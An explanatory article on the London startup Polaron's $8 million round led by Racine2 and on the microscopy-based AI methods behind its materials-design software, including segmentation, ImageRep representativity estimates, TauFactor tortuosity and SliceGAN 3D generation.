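# Polaron's $8 million funding round and its software for designing materials from microscope images

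## What did Polaron announce in February 2026, and what problem does it address?

On 3 February 2026, Polaron announced that it had raised $8 million (about €6.7 million or £5.85 million). The London company, founded by three researchers from Imperial College London, makes software for engineers who develop materials such as battery electrodes, metal alloys and ceramics. It trains AI models on microscope images of a material and measurements of how the material performs, and engineers use the results to decide how to change the way they make the material.

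### The round and its investors

Racine2, a French fund, led the round. The investment firms Speedinvest and Futurepresent also took part, as did a group of angel investors (individuals who invest their own money) from the industrial AI sector. According to Tech.eu's *Polaron completes $8M funding round for materials science intelligence*, Polaron will use the money to hire more engineers, speed up the rollout of its generative design tools, and serve growing demand from customers in the automotive, energy and other industries. The generative design tools propose new structures and settings, while the rest of the software measures existing ones.

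Accounts of the deal name different lead investors, but they almost certainly refer to the same investment. UKTN's *AI materials startup Polaron raises £6m* and BeBeez's *London-based AI startup Polaron raises €6.7 million* (2026), a repost of an EU-Startups article, name Racine2, which they describe as a fund led by Serena and Makesense. Mundell's *Materials AI spinout Polaron raises $8 million in seed funding*, on Imperial's news site, names Serena and doesn't mention Racine2. Serena, a French venture capital firm founded in 2008, runs Racine2 with Makesense, a nonprofit association that supports social entrepreneurs. Serena's *Publication sur le site internet d'informations en matière de durabilité* (2024), a disclosure under EU finance rules, lists Serena as the fund's legal entity. Alix Trébaol, whom Mundell quotes as an investor at Serena, works on Racine2, according to Serena's *Investment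 team* page.

The fund's money comes from MGEN, a mutual insurer for French public servants that covers more than 4.5 million people. MGEN wanted an impact fund, one that aims for social or environmental benefit as well as profit. It consulted about ten candidates in 2021 and picked Serena and Makesense the next year to manage €80 million, according to MGEN's *Rapport d'investissement responsable 2025* (2026). (Serena's website lists the fund at €85 million.) Most of the portfolio has little to do with materials science. It includes a running coach app, an app for new parents and a company that trains health workers. Polaron most likely falls under the fund's environmental theme, which MGEN describes as covering companies that help to use natural resources more efficiently.

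The Racine2 team has committed to give half of its carried interest, the managers' share of the fund's profits, to charity if the portfolio misses a set impact rating, according to Serena's *Article 29 of the Energy and Climate Law 2025* (2026). Serena's 2024 disclosure also describes a standard clause that requires companies with no formal social mission yet to choose three to five impact indicators and report on them every year against targets. If Polaron signed it, the company must report its environmental or social effect to its lead investor every year, as well as its sales figures.

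Racine² probably committed its money some time before the announcement. MGEN lists 14 current investments by the fund and dates eight of them to 2025. Six of the 14 companies already appear in Racine²'s *Rapport d'impact 2024* (2025), and Polaron is one of the other eight.

Mundell calls the deal a seed round. Felix, the Imperial student newspaper, explains in *Imperial spinout materials startup raises $8 million* (2026) that this is the earliest stage of startup financing. Tech.eu and UKTN don't label the round. "Seed" is a loose term, but it fits the lead investor, Racine2, which backs companies only at the seed stage or at Series A, the round that usually funds a young company's expansion in sales.

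None of these accounts gives Polaron's valuation, so readers can't work out what share of the company the investors bought. The accounts also omit the angel investors' names and how much each investor contributed. When the lead investor, Racine2, launched, Tech.eu's *MGEN, makesense and Serena Capital launch €80 million impact fund* (2022) reported that the fund would invest between €500,000 and €3 million in each company. If that limit still applied, Racine2 supplied less than half of the €6.7 million.

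### The company

Polaron came out of Imperial's Dyson School of Design Engineering. Isaac Squires is the chief executive, Steve Kench the chief technology officer and Sam Cooper the chief scientist. Cooper still holds an academic post at Imperial, and some PhD students and postdocs in Cooper's group work for Polaron part-time.

The technology grew out of publicly funded battery research. In *AI spinout Polaron to accelerate design of advanced materials*, Imperial's article on the company's launch, Silverman traces it to Kench's PhD thesis on using machine learning to characterise battery materials. Kench and Cooper both worked on a modelling project of the Faraday Institution, Britain's battery research institute. Cooper also led a project on how manufacturing settings change the internal structure of energy materials. The Henry Royce Institute's *AI that rapidly designs advanced materials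 for next-gen batteries* (2025) includes that project in the early work behind the company.

Sources disagree on when the founders set Polaron up. Challenge Works' *Introducing the winner of the first Manchester Prize* and the Henry Royce Institute date the spin-out to November 2023 in the same words, so they probably count as one source. BeBeez gives only the year 2023, while Mundell and Felix say 2024. All of these dates would fit if Polaron registered in late 2023 and launched publicly in 2024, but none of the sources gives that explanation.

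Before the venture round, Polaron's best-known funding came from the British government's Manchester Prize, an annual award from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for AI that serves the public good. The first edition drew nearly 300 entries. In May 2024 the organisers gave each of the ten finalists, including Polaron, £100,000 and a further £90,000 in computing credits. On 19 March 2025 they named Polaron the winner of the £1 million main prize. Together, the two cash awards equal a little under a fifth of what the company raised from investors less than a year later.

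The prize also helped Polaron make its case to the public. It brought many of the bolder claims about the technology to a wide audience for the first time, including that Polaron had improved the energy density of batteries by more than 10%.

### How manufacturing shapes a material from the inside

A bar of carbon steel comes out fairly soft if it is heated until it glows and then cooled slowly. If the same bar is heated again and plunged into water, it comes out hard and brittle. The ingredients are the same, but the tiny crystals inside the steel form in a different pattern when the metal cools fast, and this makes it harder and more brittle.

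That internal pattern, the *microstructure*, is the arrangement of grains, particles, pores and defects inside a material, at a scale visible under a microscope. Grains are the small crystals that make up most metals and ceramics. A *micrograph* is an image taken through a microscope, usually of a flat cut through the material. Each distinct constituent in the image is a *phase*, which can be a solid, empty space, or space that a liquid will later fill.

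The steel bar also shows the idea behind Polaron's business. Manufacturing settings shape the microstructure, which shapes how the material behaves. This is called the *process-structure-performance link*, and in Silverman's article Cooper calls it the "Holy Trinity" of advanced materials. The idea is standard materials science and much older than the company. But the link is hard to determine for a particular product on a particular production line, and a battery electrode shows why.

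### A battery electrode, step by step

A lithium-ion battery cell has two electrodes, one positive and one negative. Lithium ions travel between them through a liquid, the electrolyte, while electrons travel through an external circuit and power the car. Each electrode is a coating, usually less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, on a thin metal foil. A micrograph of a cut through the coating shows three phases.

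- **Active particles** store the lithium. In the positive electrode of an electric car they often consist of a nickel, manganese and cobalt oxide, and in the negative electrode they are usually graphite.
- **Carbon and binder** sit between the particles. The carbon conducts electrons, and the binder, a polymer, glues the particles to one another and to the foil.
- **Pores** fill the rest of the space. They carry the electrolyte, and with it the lithium ions.

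A particle can store lithium only if ions can reach it through the pores and electrons can reach it through the carbon. Because the three phases share the same space, an electrode with more active material can store more energy but has less room for pores and carbon. With too little of those, the battery charges slowly or can't use part of its capacity.

The factory settles this competition in four steps, and each one leaves a mark on the microstructure.

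The first is mixing, in which machines stir the active powder, carbon and binder into a liquid to make a slurry. Too little stirring leaves the carbon in clumps, so some particles don't touch it. Too much can break up the fine chains of carbon that carry the current.

A machine then coats moving foil with the slurry. The foil stores no energy, so a thicker coat raises the share of the battery that does. But the ions must then travel farther to reach the particles next to the foil, which slows charging.

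Drying causes a surprising amount of trouble. As ovens drive off the liquid, it evaporates from the top of the coat and can carry binder upwards. Fast drying makes this worse. The finished coat then sticks poorly to the foil, where binder is scarce, and the extra binder near the surface blocks some of the pores.

Last, heavy rollers press the dry coat. If a coat 100 micrometres thick (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre) is half pore space and is rolled down to 75, the solids still account for 50 micrometres and the pores for the other 25, so the pore share falls from a half to a third. The same amount of lithium now sits in three quarters of the volume, so the coat stores a third more energy per unit of volume. The gain for a whole battery is smaller, because the foil, the casing and the other parts take up the same room as before. But rolling also narrows the pores, closes some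 of them and, if the pressure is too high, cracks some of the particles.

Each of these choices changes the best setting for the others, so tuning them one at a time doesn't work. A thick coat holds more liquid, for example, so a drying temperature that works for a thin coat may spoil it. The number of possible recipes also grows quickly, from 625 for four settings with five possible values each to nearly ten million for ten such settings. Cooper puts the real number of parameters for an electrode in the hundreds.

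No factory can try more than a small fraction of these. To test one recipe properly, engineers have to make the electrode, build cells from it, and charge and discharge them. Testing how the cells age can take months. Silverman writes that manufacturers rely on engineers with decades of experience and on costly trial and error.

### Where the microscope comes in

Different faults can produce the same test result, so a company may miss the cause if it ignores the microstructure and only looks for patterns between its settings and its test results, as many do in some form. If a batch of cells charges too slowly, the rollers may have pressed the coat too hard, or the ovens may have dried it too fast and clogged the surface with binder. The charging test looks much the same in both cases, but the fix is to change the rollers in the first and the ovens in the second. A micrograph can tell the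 two faults apart, because over-pressing shrinks the pores throughout the coat and fast drying blocks them mostly near the top.

Factories already take such images, often for quality control, but getting reliable numbers out of them is slow. According to Polaron, as reported by BeBeez, engineers depend on scripts written for a single task and on subjective judgment. Two people who look at the same grey image may disagree about where a particle ends and a pore begins, and therefore about how much of the electrode is pore.

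Polaron describes its software as an "intelligence layer" for materials science. The software reads micrographs and recommends manufacturing settings. It first measures what is in the images, which Mundell presents as the immediate benefit for customers. It then uses the link between settings, structure and performance to search for better settings, which Mundell says will take slightly longer. The company's investors argue more broadly that the field's bottleneck is now getting materials into production.

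Mundell stresses in *Imperial AI spinout Polaron wins £1 million Manchester Prize* that the software improves products a manufacturer can already make, using its existing production line and raw materials. It doesn't look for new chemical compounds. For an electrode, that would mean keeping the same powders and machines but changing the mix, coat thickness, oven temperature or roller pressure. This limits what the software can achieve, but it also means a factory could try a recommendation without building anything new.

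Another approach is to simulate the physics of each step. Kench argues in Silverman's article that these manufacturing processes are too complex for today's best simulations, whereas a model can learn the relationships directly from images. Mundell adds that the models are fairly small, and that the data most companies already collect for quality control is often enough to start with. That seems plausible for measuring structures, but whether the data is enough for recommending settings depends a good deal on the factory. If a plant has always dried its electrodes at one temperature, its images don't show what another temperature would do, and someone will have to run new trials.

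Squires has also said that the intelligence layer will be "powered by the world's materials data". That doesn't quite fit with how Polaron described its product at launch. The models were designed to run on a manufacturer's own computers or cloud service, so that the training data and results would stay private. Battery makers guard their recipes closely and would presumably insist on this kind of privacy. But images that stay on one customer's servers can't be used to train a model for another, so unless customers agree to share them, each new customer starts mostly from its own data.

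## How does software turn a microscope image into measurements?

A computer stores a micrograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Before software can measure how much of an electrode is pore, it has to work out which pixels show pores. It does this by labelling every pixel with the phase it belongs to, a step engineers call *segmentation*. This produces a *phase map*, a copy of the image with one flat colour for each phase. All the measurements come from this map, so labelling mistakes carry through to the results.

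The best public guide to Polaron's method is the open software from Cooper's group at Imperial. In the conference abstract *Small Features; Big Impact*, Cooper (2025) writes that Polaron is supplying the group's tools to engineers. The commercial versions may well differ from the published ones.

### From a few labels to a phase map

The simplest way to segment an image is to pick a brightness cutoff and label every darker pixel as a pore. This works badly at edges. A pixel on the border between a bright particle and a dark pore is medium grey, which may also be the colour of the binder, so the segmented image can show a thin layer of binder around a particle that has none. *Machine-Learning-Driven Advanced Characterization of Battery Electrodes* (Finegan, Squires and colleagues, 2022), which all three of Polaron's founders co-wrote, advises battery researchers to avoid this method.

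*Trainable segmentation* uses more than each pixel's brightness. The software first calculates a set of numbers for each pixel, called *features*, such as the average brightness around it, the strength of any nearby edge and the roughness of the texture. Some features describe the pixel's immediate neighbours and others a wider area. An expert then paints a few strokes on the image and labels each one as pore, particle or binder. The software uses those strokes to train a classifier, usually a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It then runs the classifier on the remaining pixels to produce the phase map.

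If part of the map is wrong, the expert adds a stroke there and trains the classifier again. Once the classifier works, it can label new images of the same material without more strokes. Biologists used tools of this kind, such as Weka and ilastik, before materials scientists did. *SAMBA* (Docherty, Squires and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that runs in a web browser.

Even so, Squires told Beadle in *AI-Powered Intelligence Could Transform Materials Design* that people in industry still do nearly all of this analysis by eye. Polaron automates it but involves a human expert where necessary.

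### Features from pretrained vision models

Brightness, edges and texture aren't always enough to identify part of an image. In an electron micrograph of a human cell, the nucleus can be about as grey as the material around it. A person recognises it partly by its position inside the cell, which is hard to express with a blur or an edge filter.

Since 2024 the Imperial group has added features from DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on about 140 million images without human labels. Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper (2024), in *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation*, tested these features on 135 cell images. They labelled parts of six cells and ran the classifier on the rest. For each phase, they divided the area where the classifier's map and a reference map agreed by the area that either map gave to that phase, then averaged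 the results, so a perfect map scores 1. The standard features scored 0.40 alone and 0.81 with the DINOv2 features added.

But DINOv2 describes an image in square patches 14 pixels wide, so a hairline crack can disappear inside one patch. The 2024 method shifted the image by a pixel or two, ran the model again and averaged the results, which was slow and left edges blurred. In *Maybe you don't need a U-Net*, Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper (2025) replaced this with a small neural network that uses the original image to sharpen the patches. They trained it on 2,000 everyday photographs and no micrographs. A laptop with a modest graphics chip can now turn an image of about 2,000 by 1,000 pixels and the expert's strokes into a phase map in under ten seconds.

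With four labelled images per material, the extra features raised the score from 0.56 to 0.75 for nickel superalloys and from 0.34 to 0.64 for human cells. The score for copper ore, which the standard features already handled well, rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. None of these is a battery material. The paper also shows a four-phase battery cathode, where the new map looks much better than the old one, but gives no score for that image.

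The same paper compares the method with MicroNet, a larger neural network that other researchers had already trained on micrographs. On the nickel alloys, the Imperial method scored 0.75 after about 20 seconds, using strokes that covered a fifth of the pixels in four images. MicroNet took about four minutes to reach 0.80 and needed every pixel of those images labelled, which can take days for large micrographs. MicroNet did better with more time. Full labelling might be worthwhile for a factory that photographs the same product every day, but probably not for a team that keeps changing its recipe.

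The newest work addresses a fault in these vision models, whose features describe where a patch sits in the image as well as what it shows. Position is useful in photographs, where the sky is usually at the top, but most micrographs have no natural top or bottom. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested how well a simple linear formula could predict a patch's position from its features alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the small version of DINOv2 scored 0.86 and its successor, DINOv3, scored 0.97. The classifier may therefore treat being on the left as a sign of a pore if an expert happens to paint most of the pore strokes there.

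To fix this, they removed DINOv2's built-in position codes and replaced them with a rule that uses only the distance between patches. They then retrained the model to reproduce its original features. The prediction score fell to about zero. On two battery images, the older features had missed phases in the centre or near the bottom, while the new ones labelled the whole image evenly. This was a harsh test because the strokes were few and far apart, and more would have helped the older features too. The new model also needs about three times as much memory for a large image and handles large objects less well.

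The fix is especially important for electrodes because engineers check images for the extra binder that fast drying leaves near the top. A classifier that relies on position could label other material there as binder, or miss binder that is present.

### Why pores and binder look alike

A technician usually prepares a sample by cutting it flat with an ion beam or a laser. Where the cut crosses a pore, the microscope also picks up whatever lies deeper in the hole, much as a block of Swiss cheese shows through the holes in a slice lying on top of it. Researchers call this the *pore-back* effect. The correct label for the material at the back is "pore", even though it may look just like material at the surface.

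The mixture of carbon and binder makes this harder. It consists mostly of light elements, which give little contrast, and its details can be as small as a few millionths of a millimetre. It also has tiny pores of its own. A dark, rough patch in the image could be binder at the surface or the binder-coated back wall of a pore.

One remedy is to change the sample. In *Methods—Kintsugi imaging of battery electrodes*, Cooper, Roberts and colleagues (2022) deposit platinum to tell the pores from the carbon and binder. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Kintsugi imaging paper published in JES* (2022), the method separates all three phases unambiguously. In *Chemical staining for fundamental studies and optimization of binders in Li-ion battery*, Zankowski, Wheeler and colleagues stain the binder in negative electrodes with silver and bromine so that it shows up.

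The Faraday Institution's *Finding a needle in a haystack* reports that staining and analysis take 15 hours to measure how the binder varies through the coat, while industry wants the measurement in one hour. For now, these methods are probably more useful for checking a segmentation method than for inspecting every batch.

X-ray images have a similar problem. In *Deep learning-based segmentation of lithium-ion battery microstructures enhanced by artificially generated electrodes*, Müller, Sauter and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to label graphite, silicon, pores, and carbon and binder in 3D scans. They compared its labels with a manual segmentation, using an overlap score on which 1 is again perfect. Trained only on real scans, the network scored 0.69 for silicon but 0.38 for carbon and binder. Adding computer-generated electrodes to the training data and then applying a brightness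 cutoff raised the carbon and binder score to 0.72, a large improvement that still leaves many binder pixels mislabeled.

### What the software measures

The simplest measurement is the *volume fraction*, the share of the material that one phase takes up. The software counts the pixels labeled as that phase and divides by the total number of pixels. In a 3D image it counts *voxels*, which are small cubes instead of squares. The volume fraction of the pores is also called the porosity.

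*Pores for thought* (2020) defines *specific surface area* as the area of the boundary between one phase and the others, divided by the total volume. Lithium enters a particle through its surface, so more surface usually means faster charging. For round particles of one size, the specific surface area is three times their volume fraction divided by their radius. Particles half as wide therefore have twice the surface for the same amount of material.

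For *particle size*, the software has to separate particles that touch and then measure each one. A flat cut makes particles look too small because it misses the middle of most of them. If all the particles were spheres of the same size, the circles in the image would on average be about 79% as wide as the spheres.

The *tortuosity factor* takes more work. It says how much the winding and narrowing of the pores slow transport, and it appears in this formula:

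D_eff = D × ε / τ

D is the rate at which lithium ions diffuse through open electrolyte, and D_eff is the rate through the electrode. The pore fraction is ε and the tortuosity factor is τ. If every pore ran straight through the electrode at a constant width, τ would be 1, and diffusion would be slower only because solids take up some of the space.

A winding channel reduces the flow of ions by more than its extra length alone would. Suppose a channel of constant width bends so much that it is twice as long as the coat is thick. The difference in concentration that drives the ions is spread over twice the length, which halves the flow. For the same pore volume, the channel also has half the cross-section of a straight one, which halves the flow again, so τ is 4.

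Real pores branch, narrow and meet dead ends, so engineers calculate τ with a simulation. Polaron's three founders wrote one of the standard tools, TauFactor 2, and released it in 2023 as free, open-source software. It simulates a substance diffusing through the pores in a 3D image, from a high concentration on one face to a low one on the opposite face. Once the flow is steady, the program compares it with the flow through an empty box of the same size. The ratio of the two flows is D_eff / D, and dividing ε by this ratio gives τ. The image must be 3D because a pore that looks closed in a flat cut may continue above or below the cut. It can come from a 3D scan, or a model can generate it from a 2D micrograph.

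TauFactor can also report how tortuosity changes with depth. Cooper argues that a single number misrepresents electrodes whose structure varies from top to bottom. A thin clogged layer near the surface, for example, can slow all the ions even if the pores below are wide open.

The table compares two electrodes with invented numbers. Carbon and binder take up the remaining 5% of each.

| | Dense electrode | Open electrode |
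|---|---|---|
| Pore fraction, ε | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Tortuosity factor, τ | 3 | 2 |
| Transport compared with open electrolyte, ε / τ | 10% | 20% |
| Active material fraction | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Ions diffuse through the open electrode twice as easily as through the dense one, but it holds about 15% less storage material in the same volume. The manufacturer could make up the loss with a coat about 18% thicker, which would make the battery bulkier. Ions would then have farther to go, but the total resistance to their movement would still be about 40% lower than in the dense electrode. A car maker might choose the dense version for long range or the open one for fast charging.

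The formula also shows why the binder labels matter. Müller and colleagues calculated transport twice for electrodes that had never been charged, first with the correct phases and then with the carbon and binder counted as pore. This relabeled only about 8% of the volume, but it raised the pore fraction from 0.51 to 0.58 and lowered the tortuosity factor from 3.3 to 2.8. Both changes increase calculated transport, which rose from 0.15 to 0.21 of its free value, or by about 40%. An engineer who relied on the second figure might press the coating too hard.

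### How large an image has to be

Even a perfect phase map shows only the piece of material in the image. If that piece contains more pores than usual, the measured porosity will be too high for the electrode as a whole.

Opinion polls have the same problem, and the same mathematics applies. Suppose an image contains N independent patches, and each one has a chance φ of being pore. The 95% margin of error is then:

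1.96 × √(φ(1 − φ) / N)

For a pore fraction of 0.3, 400 patches give a margin of about ±4.5 percentage points and 10,000 give about ±0.9. To cut the margin to a fifth, the engineer needs 25 times as many patches.

An independent patch covers many pixels. If one pixel is in a pore, its neighbours probably are too, so they add little new information. The width of a patch depends on the size and spacing of the particles and pores. If it were 5 micrometres, a square image of 400 patches would be a tenth of a millimetre wide. To capture 10,000 patches in a coat 75 micrometres thick, the image would have to follow the coat for more than three millimetres. Zooming in would reduce the number of patches in the image, even if it gave more pixels.

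An engineer usually doesn't know how large the patches are. Researchers have estimated their size by comparing many images of different sizes, or by cutting one image into pieces and measuring how much the pieces vary. The second approach tends to give margins of error that are too narrow. *Prediction of microstructural representativity from a single image* (Dahari, Docherty and colleagues, 2024) presents ImageRep, a method that extracts more information from the one image.

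ImageRep measures how often two pixels a given distance apart both belong to the phase. At zero distance, the answer is just the phase fraction, say 0.3. Far apart, the two pixels have nothing to do with each other, so the answer falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. With large features it falls slowly, and with small ones it falls fast. The method adds up the excess over this final level to estimate how much the phase fraction would vary between images of the same size:

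variance ≈ (1 / C) × Σ w(r) × (T(r) − Φ²)

T(r) is the share of pixel pairs with separation r in which both pixels belong to the phase, and Φ is the phase fraction in the image. The weight w(r) accounts for there being fewer pairs at long separations. The sum stops at the distance where the curve flattens, and C is the total weight of longer separations. Dahari and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average for a material whose distant regions are independent.

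The estimate can still be wrong for any one image. Researchers measured the typical error on 77 materials, using models that can generate as many images of each material as needed. ImageRep accounts for that error in the margin it reports.

A 95% margin should contain the true value 95% of the time. In tests on 11,008 flat images, ImageRep's margins did so 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the older method of cutting the image into pieces. On 1,400 3D samples, the figures were 94.6% and 89.7%. The gap was largest for a battery separator, the porous film that keeps the two electrodes apart, where ImageRep scored 95.5% and the older method 71%. Most of the test images came from simulated materials, and the three real materials were a fuel-cell electrode and two separators. The results support the method in general, but the tests did not include a battery electrode.

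Dahari and colleagues applied it to published battery scans. For a widely used scan of a cathode, a cube about a tenth of a millimetre wide, they estimated a pore fraction of 0.365 ± 0.015. They simulated two batteries, one at each end of that range. The denser one stored about 11% more energy at low power and about 9% less at high power. The 11% figure looks too high, because the denser cathode contains only about 5% more solid. But the trade-off is the same as in the invented example, and here it appears within the margin of error of a single scan. Another well-known study would have needed to scan about 120 times the volume to get within 1% of the true fraction of active material.

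ImageRep covers volume fractions but not yet surface area or tortuosity. It assumes that the material is uniform throughout, which isn't true of an electrode with extra binder near the top. It also assumes that the phase map is correct. If the software consistently mislabels binder as pore, a larger image narrows the margin of error without correcting the measurement.

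## How can a 3D structure be generated from a 2D image?

TauFactor needs a 3D image, but most micrographs are 2D. Instead of scanning the material in 3D, an engineer can train a model on the micrograph and use it to generate a 3D structure with the same kinds of features. Polaron's software does this, according to *Better batteries, crunchier biscuits*, an article in the Royal Academy of Engineering's magazine, Ingenia. Two of the company's founders, Kench and Cooper, published a method for this, SliceGAN, in 2021.

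The generated structure is a new sample that should match the material statistically, with, for example, the same share of pores and the same range of particle shapes. It doesn't show the actual particles behind the cut, which nobody can recover from the image.

### Why a slice isn't enough

If a material looks the same in every direction, a large enough 2D slice gives the right volume fraction and surface area, but it doesn't show which pores connect in 3D. In *MicroLad*, Lee and Ahmed (2025) simulated diffusion through the pores of generated fuel-cell electrodes. Diffusion was roughly ten times as fast in the full 3D volumes as in single slices, where few paths ran all the way across.

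A useful 3D scan has to be sharp, cover enough material to be representative and show the phases clearly. A single technique rarely does all three, according to *Fusion of complementary 2D and 3D mesostructural datasets using generative adversarial networks* (Dahari, Kench and colleagues, 2022). X-ray scans cover a large volume, but binder looks much like pore in them, and they miss details smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

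The main alternative is to photograph the surface with an electron microscope, shave off a thin layer with an ion beam, and repeat. This shows details of about 10 nanometres, but only in a small volume. It takes days or weeks per sample, according to *Seeing the Middle* (Niu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). A single 2D micrograph is much quicker to take and can cover a wider area at the same resolution.

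### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The *generator* turns random numbers into images. The *critic*, often called the discriminator, scores each image on how real it looks.

Training alternates between the critic and the generator. The software first runs the critic on real and generated images and adjusts it so that the real ones score higher. It then keeps the critic fixed and adjusts the generator so that the generated images score higher. The critic is a mathematical function, so the software can calculate which small change to each number in the generator would raise the score. After thousands of rounds, the generated images have most of the features of the real ones. Each new set of random numbers given to the generator produces a different image.

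With older methods, a researcher had to choose which statistics to match, such as the average particle size. A GAN learns the features from the images. But an ordinary GAN must train on 3D volumes to generate them. *Pores for thought*, the Imperial group's 2020 paper, used an ordinary GAN, so it still depended on 3D scans.

### How SliceGAN adds the third dimension

Kench and Cooper (2021), in *Generating 3D Structures from a 2D Slice with GAN-based Dimensionality Expansion*, removed that need by cutting the generated volume into slices before scoring it. Each round of training works like this:

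1. The software draws 4,096 random numbers and arranges them as 64 small cubes, each four numbers wide.
2. The generator expands them into a cube 64 voxels wide. For every voxel, it gives the probability of each phase.
3. The software cuts the cube at every voxel along all three axes, which gives 3 × 64 = 192 slices.
4. The critic scores each slice. It also scores a patch of the same size from a random place in the real micrograph, one for every slice.
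5. The software uses the scores to adjust the critic several times, and then adjusts the generator.

Cutting along three axes makes the depth realistic. A stack of 64 good but unrelated slices would score well along one axis, but a cut across the stack would look like television static. To score well in all three directions, particles and pores have to continue properly from one slice to the next.

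The software trains each network by lowering a number called its *loss*:

critic loss = D(f) − D(r) + λ(‖∇D(k)‖ − 1)²

generator loss = −D(f)

D(f) is the critic's score for a generated slice and D(r) is its score for a real patch. If the slice scores 2 and the patch scores 5, the first two terms of the critic's loss add up to −3, and a wider gap would lower that sum further. The last term keeps the critic from widening the gap by simply scaling up all its scores. Here k is a random blend of the slice and the patch, and ‖∇D(k)‖ measures how steeply the score changes as the blended image changes. The penalty grows as the steepness moves away from 1, and λ sets its weight. This also helps the generator, which couldn't use a flat score to work out which changes improve the slice.

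SliceGAN accepts grey or colour images but works best with phase maps, so any binder that the segmentation mislabels as pore also becomes pore in the 3D volume. Training took about four hours on one graphics card. The generator could then produce 100 million voxels in a few seconds, while an earlier statistical method took hours to produce one million.

One micrograph is enough only for an *isotropic* material, which looks the same whichever way it is cut. In a composite with parallel fibres, a cut across the fibres shows circles and a cut along them shows long strips, so SliceGAN needs an image of each and a separate critic for each direction. Some electrodes may need this too, because the factory's rollers press them from only one direction.

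### Why the edges came out badly

Early versions of SliceGAN produced poor structures near the edges of the cube. Kench and Cooper traced the fault to the *transpose convolution*, the operation that enlarges the data in each layer of the generator. It spreads each input number over a block k voxels wide, places neighbouring blocks s voxels apart and adds them where they overlap. It then trims p voxels from each side.

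Fewer blocks overlap near the edges. In a 2D example with nine input numbers, blocks four pixels wide and a spacing of two, four blocks contribute to each pixel in the middle but only one to each pixel at the corners. The difference grows with every layer, and in a typical generator about a thousand times as many parameters contribute to the centre as to the edge. That hardly matters for a portrait, where the face is in the middle, but the edges of a material affect the simulated flow as much as any other part.

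Kench and Cooper give three rules that keep the information even:

- **s < k**, so that neighbouring blocks overlap and features join up.
- **k is a multiple of s**, because other values leave a checkerboard pattern.
- **p ≥ k − s**, which trims off the thin region at the edge.

SliceGAN mostly uses k = 4, s = 2 and p = 2. The cube grows from 4 voxels wide to 6, 10, 18 and 34, and a last layer that trims slightly more brings it to 64. A trained generator can make larger volumes from a larger block of random numbers. *Big-Volume SliceGAN for Improving a Synthetic 3D Microstructure Image* (Sugiura, Ogawa and colleagues, 2023) used a block 18 numbers wide to generate a cube 512 voxels wide.

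With this design, every 32nd plane of the volume comes from the same combination of the generator's internal numbers, so SliceGAN can't learn a density that changes gradually from one side to the other. It could therefore miss the clogged layer that fast drying leaves near the top of a battery electrode, and the calculated tortuosity factor could be badly wrong.

### How closely the volumes match

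Kench and Cooper tried the method on seven materials. Most of the results looked realistic, but some boundaries between crystal grains came out curved or broken. A colour image of steel also gave a poorer result than the phase maps.

The most useful test was on a battery cathode that other researchers had already scanned in 3D. Kench and Cooper trained SliceGAN on flat sections of the scan, then compared 100 volumes it generated with 100 pieces of the scan and 100 volumes from the GAN in *Pores for thought*, which had trained on 3D data. The typical volume fraction, surface area and diffusion rate were very close to the real values, although their spread differed somewhat, especially for diffusion.

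The diffusion result is the strongest evidence for SliceGAN because no single slice contains that information, but the result covers only one material. The training sections also came from throughout the scan, which was probably easier than working from a single micrograph, as a customer might.

Kench, Squires and colleagues (2022), in *MicroLib*, tried many more materials. They started with 818 micrographs from DoITPoMS, a free online library, and kept 87 after removing images that were unevenly lit, too poor in quality, or showed too few features. They also removed materials that looked different from different directions. For 78 of the 87, they compared the generated volume with the original image:

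| Property | Agreement between image and volume |
|---|---|
| Volume fraction | Average error of 4.7% |
| Surface area | Average error of 4.3% |
| Two-point correlation | Curves very similar in the examples shown |

The errors are relative, so a 4.7% error in a pore fraction of 0.30 is about 0.014. The two-point correlation is the curve that ImageRep calculates from pairs of pixels.

Five samples had larger errors in volume fraction. Such an error can indicate a problem with the image, as it did for one of these samples. Its micrograph contained mostly ovals of about the same size. If the ovals were cuts through egg-shaped particles, some cuts would pass near the ends and show much smaller ovals, but the image had hardly any. No isotropic 3D structure could produce such an image, so SliceGAN's output was a compromise between matching the shapes and matching the volume fraction. Three new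 training runs gave almost the same wrong values.

MicroLib shows that SliceGAN works on a wide range of materials, from biological samples to steels. It provides little evidence about whether the generated structures are accurate in depth, because Kench and colleagues had no 3D scans to compare them with and all three properties can be measured from a flat image.

### Adding a 3D scan

If a blurry 3D scan exists, a generator can use it as a guide. Dahari, Kench, Squires and Cooper combined a low-resolution scan, which shows where the large particles are, with a sharp micrograph, which shows the fine detail and the binder. Their generator takes the scan and random numbers as input, and the critic compares slices with the micrograph as before. The software also blurs and shrinks the generated volume to the scan's resolution, compares it with the scan voxel by voxel, and adds a penalty to the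 generator's loss if the difference is above a small threshold.

They tested this on three materials that had a detailed 3D volume for comparison. The results agreed well, including for transport, but in the battery cathode test SliceGAN had generated the "real" volume. The fuel-cell test is more convincing because its data came from a microscope. In that test, the density of the lines where all three phases meet was about 5% too low.

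They then combined a real cathode scan, with voxels 400 nanometres wide, with a micrograph whose pixels were 50 nanometres wide. This produced a cube about a tenth of a millimetre wide, containing roughly eight billion voxels. The binder looked much more realistic than in an earlier version of the same scan, to which other researchers had added binder using statistics from the micrograph.

The new volume's composition is less reassuring, with binder making up 51% of it, compared with 11% in the earlier version. The scan contained about 40% active material, which would leave only about 9% for pores. That seems too low for a working cathode. Dahari and colleagues acknowledge that the micrograph wasn't representative and that pore-backs may have made binder look too common in it. The critic can't correct this kind of error because it uses the micrograph as its reference.

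### Newer methods

SliceGAN is five years old and wasn't the first of its kind. Sadeghkhani, Bennett and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 papers in *A Decade of Generative Adversarial Networks for Porous Material Reconstruction* and credited Valsecchi and colleagues with the first successful 2D-to-3D GAN for porous materials. They described SliceGAN's even information density as a critical technical contribution. The largest volumes in the field have grown from 64 voxels a side to 2,200.

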